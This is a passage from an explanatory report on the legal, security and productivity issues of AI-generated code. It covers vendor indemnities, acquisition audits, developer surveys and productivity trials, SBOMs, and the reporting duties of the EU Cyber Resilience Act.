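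| Vendor | Announced | Who it covered | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, including GitHub Copilot | September 2023 | Paying commercial customers who used the built-in filters | Defend copyright claims and pay judgments or settlements |
| OpenAI | November 2023 | ChatGPT Enterprise and programming-interface customers | Defend copyright claims and pay the costs |
| Anthropic | December 2023 | Commercial customers making authorised use of the service | Defend copyright claims and pay approved settlements or judgments |

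These are the promises as the companies announced them, and the conditions may have changed since. Black Duck's description fits free and personal accounts better than business contracts.

An indemnity also covers less than it seems to. Under Microsoft's condition, the company could lose its protection if a developer switches off a filter. Indemnities in software contracts also commonly exclude claims caused by the customer's own changes or by combining the vendor's material with something else, and developers do both all the time. If the calendar's developer edits a copied function and builds it into the product, the company and the vendor may disagree about whether the indemnity still applies.

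Even if the vendor pays, a court could still order the company to stop selling the calendar, and the company's developers would have to replace the function. If the assistant had imported a GPL library by its proper name, the vendor could reasonably say that the customer could have read the licence and should have followed it.

### What a buyer's lawyers ask for

Black Duck says a GPL violation can derail an acquisition, and that sellers often discover the problem during the buyer's checks, when fixing it may require substantial rewriting. Taylor Wessing also describes AI-related licence violations as potential deal-breakers.

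A buyer's lawyers normally want the seller to warrant (promise in the contract) that it owns its software and complies with the licences of everything in it. AI-written code makes it harder to give this warranty without exceptions. The table lists the evidence a careful buyer would want and what a bad answer could cost.

| Buyer's concern | What to ask for | Possible cost to the seller |
|---|---|---|
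| Someone else's code in the product | An SBOM, licence notices and an audit with snippet matching | Replacing the code, a delayed sale, and liability for copies already sold |
| No copyright in core code | Records of human design, writing and editing | A lower price, if competitors could lawfully copy the code |
| Secrets sent to a vendor | The assistants and account types in use, with their terms on training and retention | Replacing exposed passwords, and a weaker claim to trade secrets |
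| A component whose new licence is in dispute | The version in use and the licence it came under | Returning to an older version or replacing the component |
| Reliance on a vendor's indemnity | The contract, and proof that the company met its conditions | Paying for a claim that the vendor refuses to cover |

A small audit finding can delay payment of a large sum. Suppose a buyer offers $20 million for the calendar's maker, and the audit finds one copied GPL function in the version customers install. Rewriting the function might take two days, but the buyer could still insist on holding back $1 million of the price for 18 months in case the function's author makes a claim over copies already sold. These figures are invented, but buyers commonly hold back part of the price to cover a known risk.

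Sellers can reduce the delay by commissioning an audit before they look for a buyer. They can then replace the function in advance, though they may still have to disclose that earlier versions contained it.

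## What organisations gain, what they check and what European law requires

Companies accept the security and legal risks of AI-written code because they expect to build software faster. The OSSRA audits examine finished code and don't record how long it took to write, so the evidence on productivity comes from surveys and experiments.

### Eight hours a week

In March 2026 UserEvidence, a research firm working for Black Duck, surveyed 831 people in software engineering and operations at companies with at least 500 employees. Black Duck's *The State of AI-Powered Software Development* reports that 92% credited coding assistants with better productivity and faster releases, and 58% called the improvement major. The average time saved was eight hours per developer per week.

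Respondents estimated this saving by choosing from ranges. The most common answer was 6 to 10 hours (36%), followed by 3 to 5 (27%), and 15% chose more than 15. The midpoints of the ranges average a little over eight hours, so the figure summarises the answers fairly. But most respondents were describing other people's work. Executives and senior leaders made up 52% of the sample, and technical contributors, such as developers and architects, 13%, or about 108 people.

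Top executives were much more positive than technical contributors. Among top executives, 74% reported a major improvement, compared with 38% of technical contributors, and 48% rated the quality of AI-written code as excellent, compared with 8%. Black Duck suggests that leaders may not see the problems, perhaps because technical staff fix them first.

Executives may also be more optimistic about software projects in general. In June 2025 Black Duck commissioned a survey of 785 people who work on embedded software, which is built into cars and other devices. Black Duck (2025) reported that 86% of chief technology officers and directors considered their projects successful, compared with 56% of hands-on developers. A sample with more developers would probably have put the figure for major improvements below 58%.

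It is also unclear whether the eight hours are a net saving. About 90% of the teams had problems with AI-written code, and the most common bottlenecks were manual review (52%), security testing (51%) and rework (48%). In the earlier example, each developer at the calendar company accepted 20 substantial functions a week. If an assistant saves a developer eight hours before review, checking and correcting these functions at 24 minutes each would use up the whole saving. At 15 minutes each, the developer would still save three hours.

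Black Duck's *AI Coding Hits 97% Enterprise Adoption* (2026), the press release for the survey, calls governance "a direct ROI multiplier". Its evidence is that 90% of respondents with full governance of their assistants reported a major improvement, compared with 44% of the others. This large gap doesn't show that governance caused the gains. Well-run companies may be better at both governing assistants and benefiting from them, and some executives may be inclined to rate both their company's governance and its gains highly.

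### Experiments on productivity

A 2025 trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, showed how unreliable such estimates can be. The trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, involved 16 developers and 246 tasks from large projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. Developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

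The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest, because the tools date from early 2025 and the developers knew their projects unusually well. The error in their estimates is still relevant to the eight-hour figure, because they got the direction of the effect wrong shortly after doing the work themselves.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 and reported the results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers took 4% less, but both margins of error included the possibility of no effect. METR thought the true gains were probably larger, because many developers had kept tasks out of the trial that they didn't want to do without AI, so the tasks most suited to AI were the most likely to be missing.

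Another experiment tested what developers learn while using an assistant. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin of Anthropic asked 52 developers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar Python library. Those with a chat-style assistant finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. They then averaged 50% on a quiz about the library, compared with 67% for those without it. Developers who don't understand a library are less likely to notice during review that an assistant has misused it.

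These experiments tested older tools than the agents available in December 2026, which can finish a day's work on their own. Saving eight hours a week with those agents is plausible, but the experiments neither confirm that figure nor rule out a larger one.

### How many companies check AI-written code

The 24% figure for full evaluation, which Black Duck uses throughout its OSSRA publicity, comes from a survey published in December 2025. According to Seals's *Black Duck Report Reveals Software Supply Chains Vulnerable* (2025), the survey covered 540 software security leaders and practitioners, 95% of whom said their organisations used AI tools in development. The breakdown below is from Sivesind's *AI Is Rewriting Software Faster than It Can Be Secured* (2025).

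| What the organisation checks in AI-written code | Share |
|---|---|
| Security | 76% |
| Quality | 56% |
| Intellectual-property or licence risk | 54% |
| All of these | 24% |

If every company that checked licences had also made the other checks, the share making all of them would be 54%. If the checks were independent of each other, it would be 0.76 × 0.56 × 0.54, or 23%. The actual share is very close to 23%, so companies don't seem to adopt the checks together. One plausible reason is that different departments are responsible for them.

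The percentages don't show how thorough the checks are. A company that scans every change and one that scans once a year could both say they check for security. A licence check that covers only manifests would also count, though it can't find copied passages of code.

The 30% with full governance in March 2026 isn't evidence of an improvement on the 24%, because it measures how companies manage the assistants rather than how they examine the code. Black Duck defines full governance as formal approval, central management and active monitoring, so a company could meet the definition without ever looking for copied code. Another 44% had approval policies but limited monitoring, and about a quarter had only informal guidelines or left the choice to developers.

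In an older survey published by Synopsys, 52% of respondents said their teams used AI to generate code, and 32% had processes for evaluating it. The three results don't form a trend because each came from a different question.

### Confidence, risks and benefits

Companies are much more confident than their checks seem to justify. In the survey of 540, 77% were very or extremely confident that they could secure AI-written code, according to Sivesind. Black Duck's *Balancing AI Usage and Risk in 2025* (2025), based on a separate survey of 1,001 software and security professionals in July and August 2025, reports that 94% were confident that they could keep assistants from introducing code with risky licence obligations, including 11% who were only slightly confident. The remaining 83% is still far above the 54% in the first survey who checked for such risks.

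In the survey of 1,001 respondents, 57% agreed that AI assistants had introduced new security risks or made problems harder to detect, while 63% agreed that assistants had improved their ability to write secure code and deal with risks. Both can be true, although Black Duck calls them "completely contradictory". An assistant can suggest a safe database command in one file and a vulnerable library in another. At least 20% of respondents agreed with both statements, since the two shares add up to 120%. The survey had no question about which effect was larger.

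OpenSSF reports that in the Linux Foundation's 2026 survey of 308 people working on security, 60% said AI tools had increased the number of external dependencies in their code, while 16% said the opposite. Teams reviewed transitive dependencies only about half the time, and 58% said they shipped code too fast for security review to keep up.

The 60% figure supports Black Duck's view that assistants add components, but it isn't conclusive because it comes from a survey of impressions. Respondents may have noticed their dependencies growing while they adopted AI and assumed that AI was the cause. The two studies of agents' pull requests gave very different counts of new dependencies, and the survey can't show which count is right.

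All these surveys depend on what respondents know and are willing to admit. Security chiefs may not know what developers paste into a chat window, and the legal department may run scans that developers don't know about. The survey of 1,001 people included 237 chief information security officers but only 79 people whose job title was developer or programmer. Several respondents may also work for the same company, so "24% of organisations" means 24% of respondents.

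Black Duck paid for its surveys and sells products that address the problems they describe. UserEvidence says it doesn't let clients alter results, and the unflattering gap between executives and technical staff suggests that Black Duck didn't hide inconvenient answers. Sponsorship probably affects which questions are asked and which findings are publicised more than it affects the answers themselves. For example, the finding that 57% saw new risks is a better argument for buying a scanner than the finding that 63% saw better security.

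### Why Black Duck gives three adoption figures

Black Duck's pages about the 2026 OSSRA give three different figures for the share of organisations using coding assistants. The published survey answers explain two of them and probably the third.

| Figure | Where it appears | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | Black Duck, launch post | Survey of 1,001, counting everyone who used assistants with permission, even rarely |
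| 67% | Black Duck, full report | The same survey, without those who used them rarely |
| 57% | Black Duck's *When development outpaces security* (2026), the download page | Survey of 540, where 57% said they relied on coding assistants |

In the survey of 1,001 respondents, 13% used assistants constantly, 31% frequently, 23% sometimes and 18% rarely. The first three groups add up to 67%, and all four to 85%. Another 11% used assistants without permission, which brings the total to 96%, close to the 97% in the March 2026 survey.

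The adoption figure is 57% on the download page and 97% in the June press release. Most of that difference probably reflects different questions rather than growth over a few months. Black Duck's survey of embedded software had already found 89% in June 2025.

Black Duck is also inconsistent about AI models. The full OSSRA report says that 97% of organisations use open-source models in their "development workflows", but the survey question was whether they used such models in the software they build, including internal tools. Only 39% of those respondents used them in commercial products. Black Duck's figure of 49% for models in shipped software comes from the survey of 540.

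### Assistants used without permission

Black Duck uses the term "shadow AI" for assistants that developers use without approval. It says that 71% of companies that ban coding assistants acknowledge that developers use them anyway. Black Duck does not show how it calculated this figure, but it matches the answers to its survey of 1,001 respondents. About 107 chose "unverified/unmonitored usage without permission" and about 44 chose "never/not permitted", so the first group is 71% of the two combined.

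If that is how Black Duck reached the figure, it doesn't support the claim. The first group may include people whose companies had no policy, since using a tool without permission isn't the same as breaking a ban. The second may include teams that were free to use assistants but didn't want to. The 71% would also be based on 151 individuals, not a sample of companies with bans.

The figure in the launch post is 76%, again without a source. This could be a copying error, because 76% is also the share of organisations that check AI-written code for security.

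The simpler figures on unauthorised use are more useful. In the survey of 1,001, 11% reported use without permission. In the survey of embedded software, 18% of companies had developers using assistants against company policy. Both figures may be too low, because some developers will hide their use and some managers won't know about it.

Outright bans had become rare by March 2026, when only 1% or 2% of respondents said their organisation didn't allow assistants. Even if a company permits one assistant, developers may use another without approval or work through a personal account. The company then has no say over what the vendor does with its code and no record of what the assistant wrote.

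Black Duck attributes unapproved use to pressure to work faster, poor approved alternatives, weak enforcement and a belief that assistants are harmless. Its argument against bans is plausible, but its surveys don't compare similar companies with and without bans. Approving a good assistant is still a sensible policy, because it removes most of the reason to use another one secretly.

### Tagging and review rules

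A company has to record which code AI wrote if it wants to check that code separately or find it later. Black Duck found that 40% of respondents used automatic tags in their editor or code repository, and 38% relied on developers to note their use of AI when they proposed a change. Another 16% used an outside tool to flag code that AI may have written, and 7% didn't track it systematically.

An automatic tag works roughly as follows:

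1. The assistant writes the date parser, and the editor records the lines, the name of the model and the date.
2. When the developer saves the change to the project's history, the record goes with it as a label.
3. A program that checks each proposed change reads the label and applies the company's rules, such as running a snippet scan on any labelled function of more than ten lines.
4. The label stays in the history. If the company later learns that the model tends to reproduce a particular GPL library, it can search for everything the model wrote.

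Tags can be wrong. An editor may record code copied from a chat window as typed, and a yes-or-no tag doesn't show which parts of a generated function a developer rewrote. Written notes depend on memory and honesty, yet 17% of the respondents who claimed full governance relied on them. Identifying AI-written code with an outside tool is harder still, because a person and a model can write identical code.

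A good tag can also support a copyright claim in the developers' own changes, though any prompts stored with it may contain confidential information.

Black Duck recommends recording which code came from AI, but also advises companies not to treat AI-written code as a separate category. Companies can follow both recommendations if they use the record only where origin matters, such as for copied passages, copyright and later investigations. Security scans should still cover all code, because a vulnerable library is equally dangerous whether a person or an AI added it.

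Review rules determine what happens before a change enters the product. The calendar's maker could require three things:

- The project's main version accepts no change until a person other than the one who prompted the assistant has approved it.
- A change to the manifest needs separate approval, so that a new library gets attention even when it arrives inside a large block of code.
- Code that handles passwords, payments or text from strangers goes to someone with security training.

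Automatic checks can enforce the first two, which depend on facts recorded in the repository, but they can't ensure that the reviewer reads the code. If agents produce changes faster than people can read them, reviewers may start approving code they haven't read. This is one reason to limit the size of each change and to have scanners and AI reviewers remove obvious faults first.

In the March survey, 86% of respondents wanted AI to check AI-written code for security flaws, and 56% preferred a separate security agent to the model that wrote the code. A separate agent is less likely to repeat the same mistake, though two agents built on similar models may miss the same flaws. Only 16% wanted AI to make security fixes without a person's approval, and they wanted this only outside the live product.

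### What an SBOM can show

Unlike a tag, an SBOM lists the components in a product, whoever chose them. Companies usually generate it when they build the product, in the standard CycloneDX or SPDX format. Each entry typically gives a component's name, version, supplier and licence, along with an identifier that other programs can look up. The file can also record which components depend on which others.

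An SBOM mainly helps a company find affected products quickly. When someone publishes a flaw in the library regex, the calendar's maker can search its SBOMs and find that the calendar contains regex because dateparser needs it. The list has to match the version customers are running, so the company needs a new one for each release.

An SBOM can list every package a project installs and still omit copied code. If an assistant reproduces forty lines from a GPL-licensed date library that the project never installed, there is no package name or version to list. SPDX can record snippets, but someone has to find the passage and identify its source first. If snippet matching misses a paraphrase, the SBOM will omit it too. An SBOM also doesn't list flaws in first-party code, whether a person or an assistant wrote it.

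Many companies produce SBOMs for only some of their products. In the embedded software survey, Black Duck found that 71% of companies produced them, more often because customers and partners asked (39%) than because of regulations (32%). That 71% probably includes companies that produce them for a single product. Sivesind reports that in the survey of 540, only 38% produced them for all their software.

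Black Duck presents SBOMs as a way to fix flaws faster. Among respondents who always validated their suppliers' SBOMs, 59% typically fixed critical vulnerabilities within a day, compared with 45% overall. Part of this difference may be because well-staffed security teams both validate SBOMs and fix vulnerabilities quickly.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union has made some of these practices compulsory. Its Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), Regulation 2024/2847, covers "products with digital elements", which means software and connected devices sold in the EU, wherever the manufacturer is based. The act would cover a calendar program that customers install, but generally not a calendar that exists only as a website. It does cover online services that a product needs to work.

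The act entered into force in December 2024. Its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, and most of the rest will apply from 11 December 2027. The reporting duties also cover products that were already on the market.

A manufacturer must report any actively exploited vulnerability in its product. *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026) discusses the act's definition, which requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw in a system without the owner's permission. The manufacturer must also report severe incidents, such as an attacker inserting malicious code into an update.

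Suppose the calendar's maker learns at 9 a.m. on a Monday that attackers are using the moment.js flaw to disable a customer's server. The deadlines in the text published by the European Union would work like this:

| Report | Deadline in the act | For the calendar |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after becoming aware | Tuesday, 9 a.m. |
| Notification, with general details of the flaw, the attack and any protective steps | 72 hours after becoming aware | Thursday, 9 a.m. |
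| Final report, with the flaw's severity and impact and details of the fix | 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available | If the fix comes out on Friday, two weeks after that Friday |

After a severe incident, the manufacturer must send the final report within a month of its 72-hour notification. It must also tell affected users about the problem and how to protect themselves. The reports go to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The act doesn't require manufacturers to publish their notifications, although Brombach describes this reporting as publishing "a public report".

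From December 2027, manufacturers must also build security into the product, check the components they use and handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period. That period must reflect how long people can be expected to use the product, and must last at least five years unless the expected use is shorter.

The act requires an SBOM in a common machine-readable format that covers "at the very least" the product's top-level dependencies. The calendar's SBOM could meet that minimum by listing dateparser but not the four libraries it needs. Because 64% of the components in a typical codebase are transitive, an SBOM limited to the legal minimum could omit most of the product's open-source code. Black Duck says that organisations must document transitive dependencies too, but it takes this from draft guidance by CISA, an American agency. Documenting them is still good advice, because a manufacturer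 is responsible for flaws in those dependencies whether or not its SBOM lists them.

Manufacturers don't have to publish their SBOMs, but market surveillance authorities can ask for them. ENISA and the CSIRTs are separate from these authorities under the act, although Black Duck gives them as examples.

Components whose developers have stopped work will be a practical problem. The act doesn't forbid them, but the manufacturer still has to deal with their flaws. Tim Mackey of Black Duck told Help Net Security that a supplier should provide security updates for a product's whole life, even if it contains such a component. If the calendar used an abandoned library with a flaw, its maker would have to fix the flaw itself or replace the library.

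The duties are the same whether a person or an assistant wrote the code, so a company can't excuse a vulnerable library by saying that an agent chose it. The act covers only cybersecurity, so a product could comply with it and still contain licence conflicts or copied GPL code.

### Errors in Black Duck's summary of the act

The OSSRA includes a long summary of the CRA, which is mostly sound but differs from the law on several points.

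| Subject | Black Duck's summary | The act |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the 24 hours | Learning that a flaw is exploitable, for example because demonstration code exists | Learning that attackers have exploited it |
| What starts the 72 hours | Confirming that the product may be affected | The same moment that starts the 24 hours |
| Who must report | Manufacturers, distributors and importers | Manufacturers |
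| Condition of a product when sold | No known vulnerabilities | No known *exploitable* vulnerabilities |
| How long updates must stay available | 10 years after the support period ends | 10 years after each update's release, or until the support period ends if that is later |

The first error has the largest practical effect because demonstration code exists for many flaws that attackers never use. The average codebase in the audit has 237 distinct vulnerabilities. If 1.4% of known flaws are exploited, as VulnCheck estimates, attackers would exploit about three of them. The true number could be higher, since attackers favour popular components, but reporting every exploitable flaw would still be far more work than reporting only the exploited ones. Help Net Security repeated the mistake, writing that the deadlines start with awareness of "an exploitable issue".

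Other official summaries match the text. In the European Parliament's summary, *Cyber Resilience Act*, the 72 hours start when the manufacturer becomes aware of the active exploitation. A company that followed Black Duck and waited until it had confirmed the effect on its own product could therefore report late.

Importers must tell the manufacturer about any vulnerability they learn of, and inform the authorities if the product presents a significant cybersecurity risk. But they don't file the 24-hour report.

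Black Duck's figure can overstate by years how long an update must stay available. If the calendar has a five-year support period and its maker releases an update at the end of the first year, the update has to stay available until the end of year 11. Black Duck's version would extend that to the end of year 15.

It is less clear whether a manufacturer must report a flaw that attackers have exploited only in other products. The definition refers to exploitation in "a system", without saying that the system must be running the manufacturer's own product. CVE-2020-11023, the jQuery flaw found in 28% of the audited codebases, is on CISA's list of flaws that attackers have exploited. On a literal reading, a company that ships an affected copy might have to report it even if nobody has attacked its product. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) seems narrower,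 since it describes flaws "known to be currently exploited". A company with old copies of jQuery should consult the reporting section of the Commission's guidance on the act or, better still, update the library.

### The first months of reporting

ENISA opened the reporting platform on 11 September 2026, the day the duties began. Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, describes a fairly basic first version. The platform is in English only, and companies have to enter each report in a web form because other software can't yet submit reports automatically. ENISA says it may add automatic submission later.

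The manufacturer also has to choose the right national CSIRT, usually the one in the country where it makes most of its decisions about product security. If it chooses wrongly, it may have to submit the report again. Because the first warning is due within 24 hours, companies should identify the right CSIRT before they have anything to report. They can also register staff in advance, and new users may file up to 20 notifications while a CSIRT verifies their link to the company.

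According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, the Commission supplemented the act in December 2025 with rules on when a CSIRT may delay sharing a report with other countries. The rules address the worry that details of an unfixed flaw could leak as more agencies receive them. Black Duck says the timeline allows for "coordinated embargoes". That is true of this later sharing, but an embargo doesn't extend the manufacturer's own deadlines.

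Open-source stewards, organisations such as foundations that provide lasting support for open-source projects, have lighter duties. Markovic says their duty to report begins in December 2027. ENISA's factsheet describes the duties of stewards and manufacturers together but gives the September 2026 date only for manufacturers.

Fines for breaking the main security or reporting rules can reach €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The article on fines applies from December 2027, 15 months after the reporting duty began, because the closing provisions, which Prighter reproduces, bring forward only the article on reporting and the chapter on the bodies that assess products.

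It is too early to judge whether manufacturers' reports improve security. ENISA must use them to prepare its first report on cybersecurity trends by September 2028 for the Cooperation Group, through which EU governments coordinate cybersecurity policy. The manufacturers' reports could eventually show how often attackers exploit open-source components in commercial products, which the OSSRA's vulnerability counts can't show. They are less likely to show how often an AI assistant was responsible, because the act doesn't require manufacturers to say who or what wrote the code.
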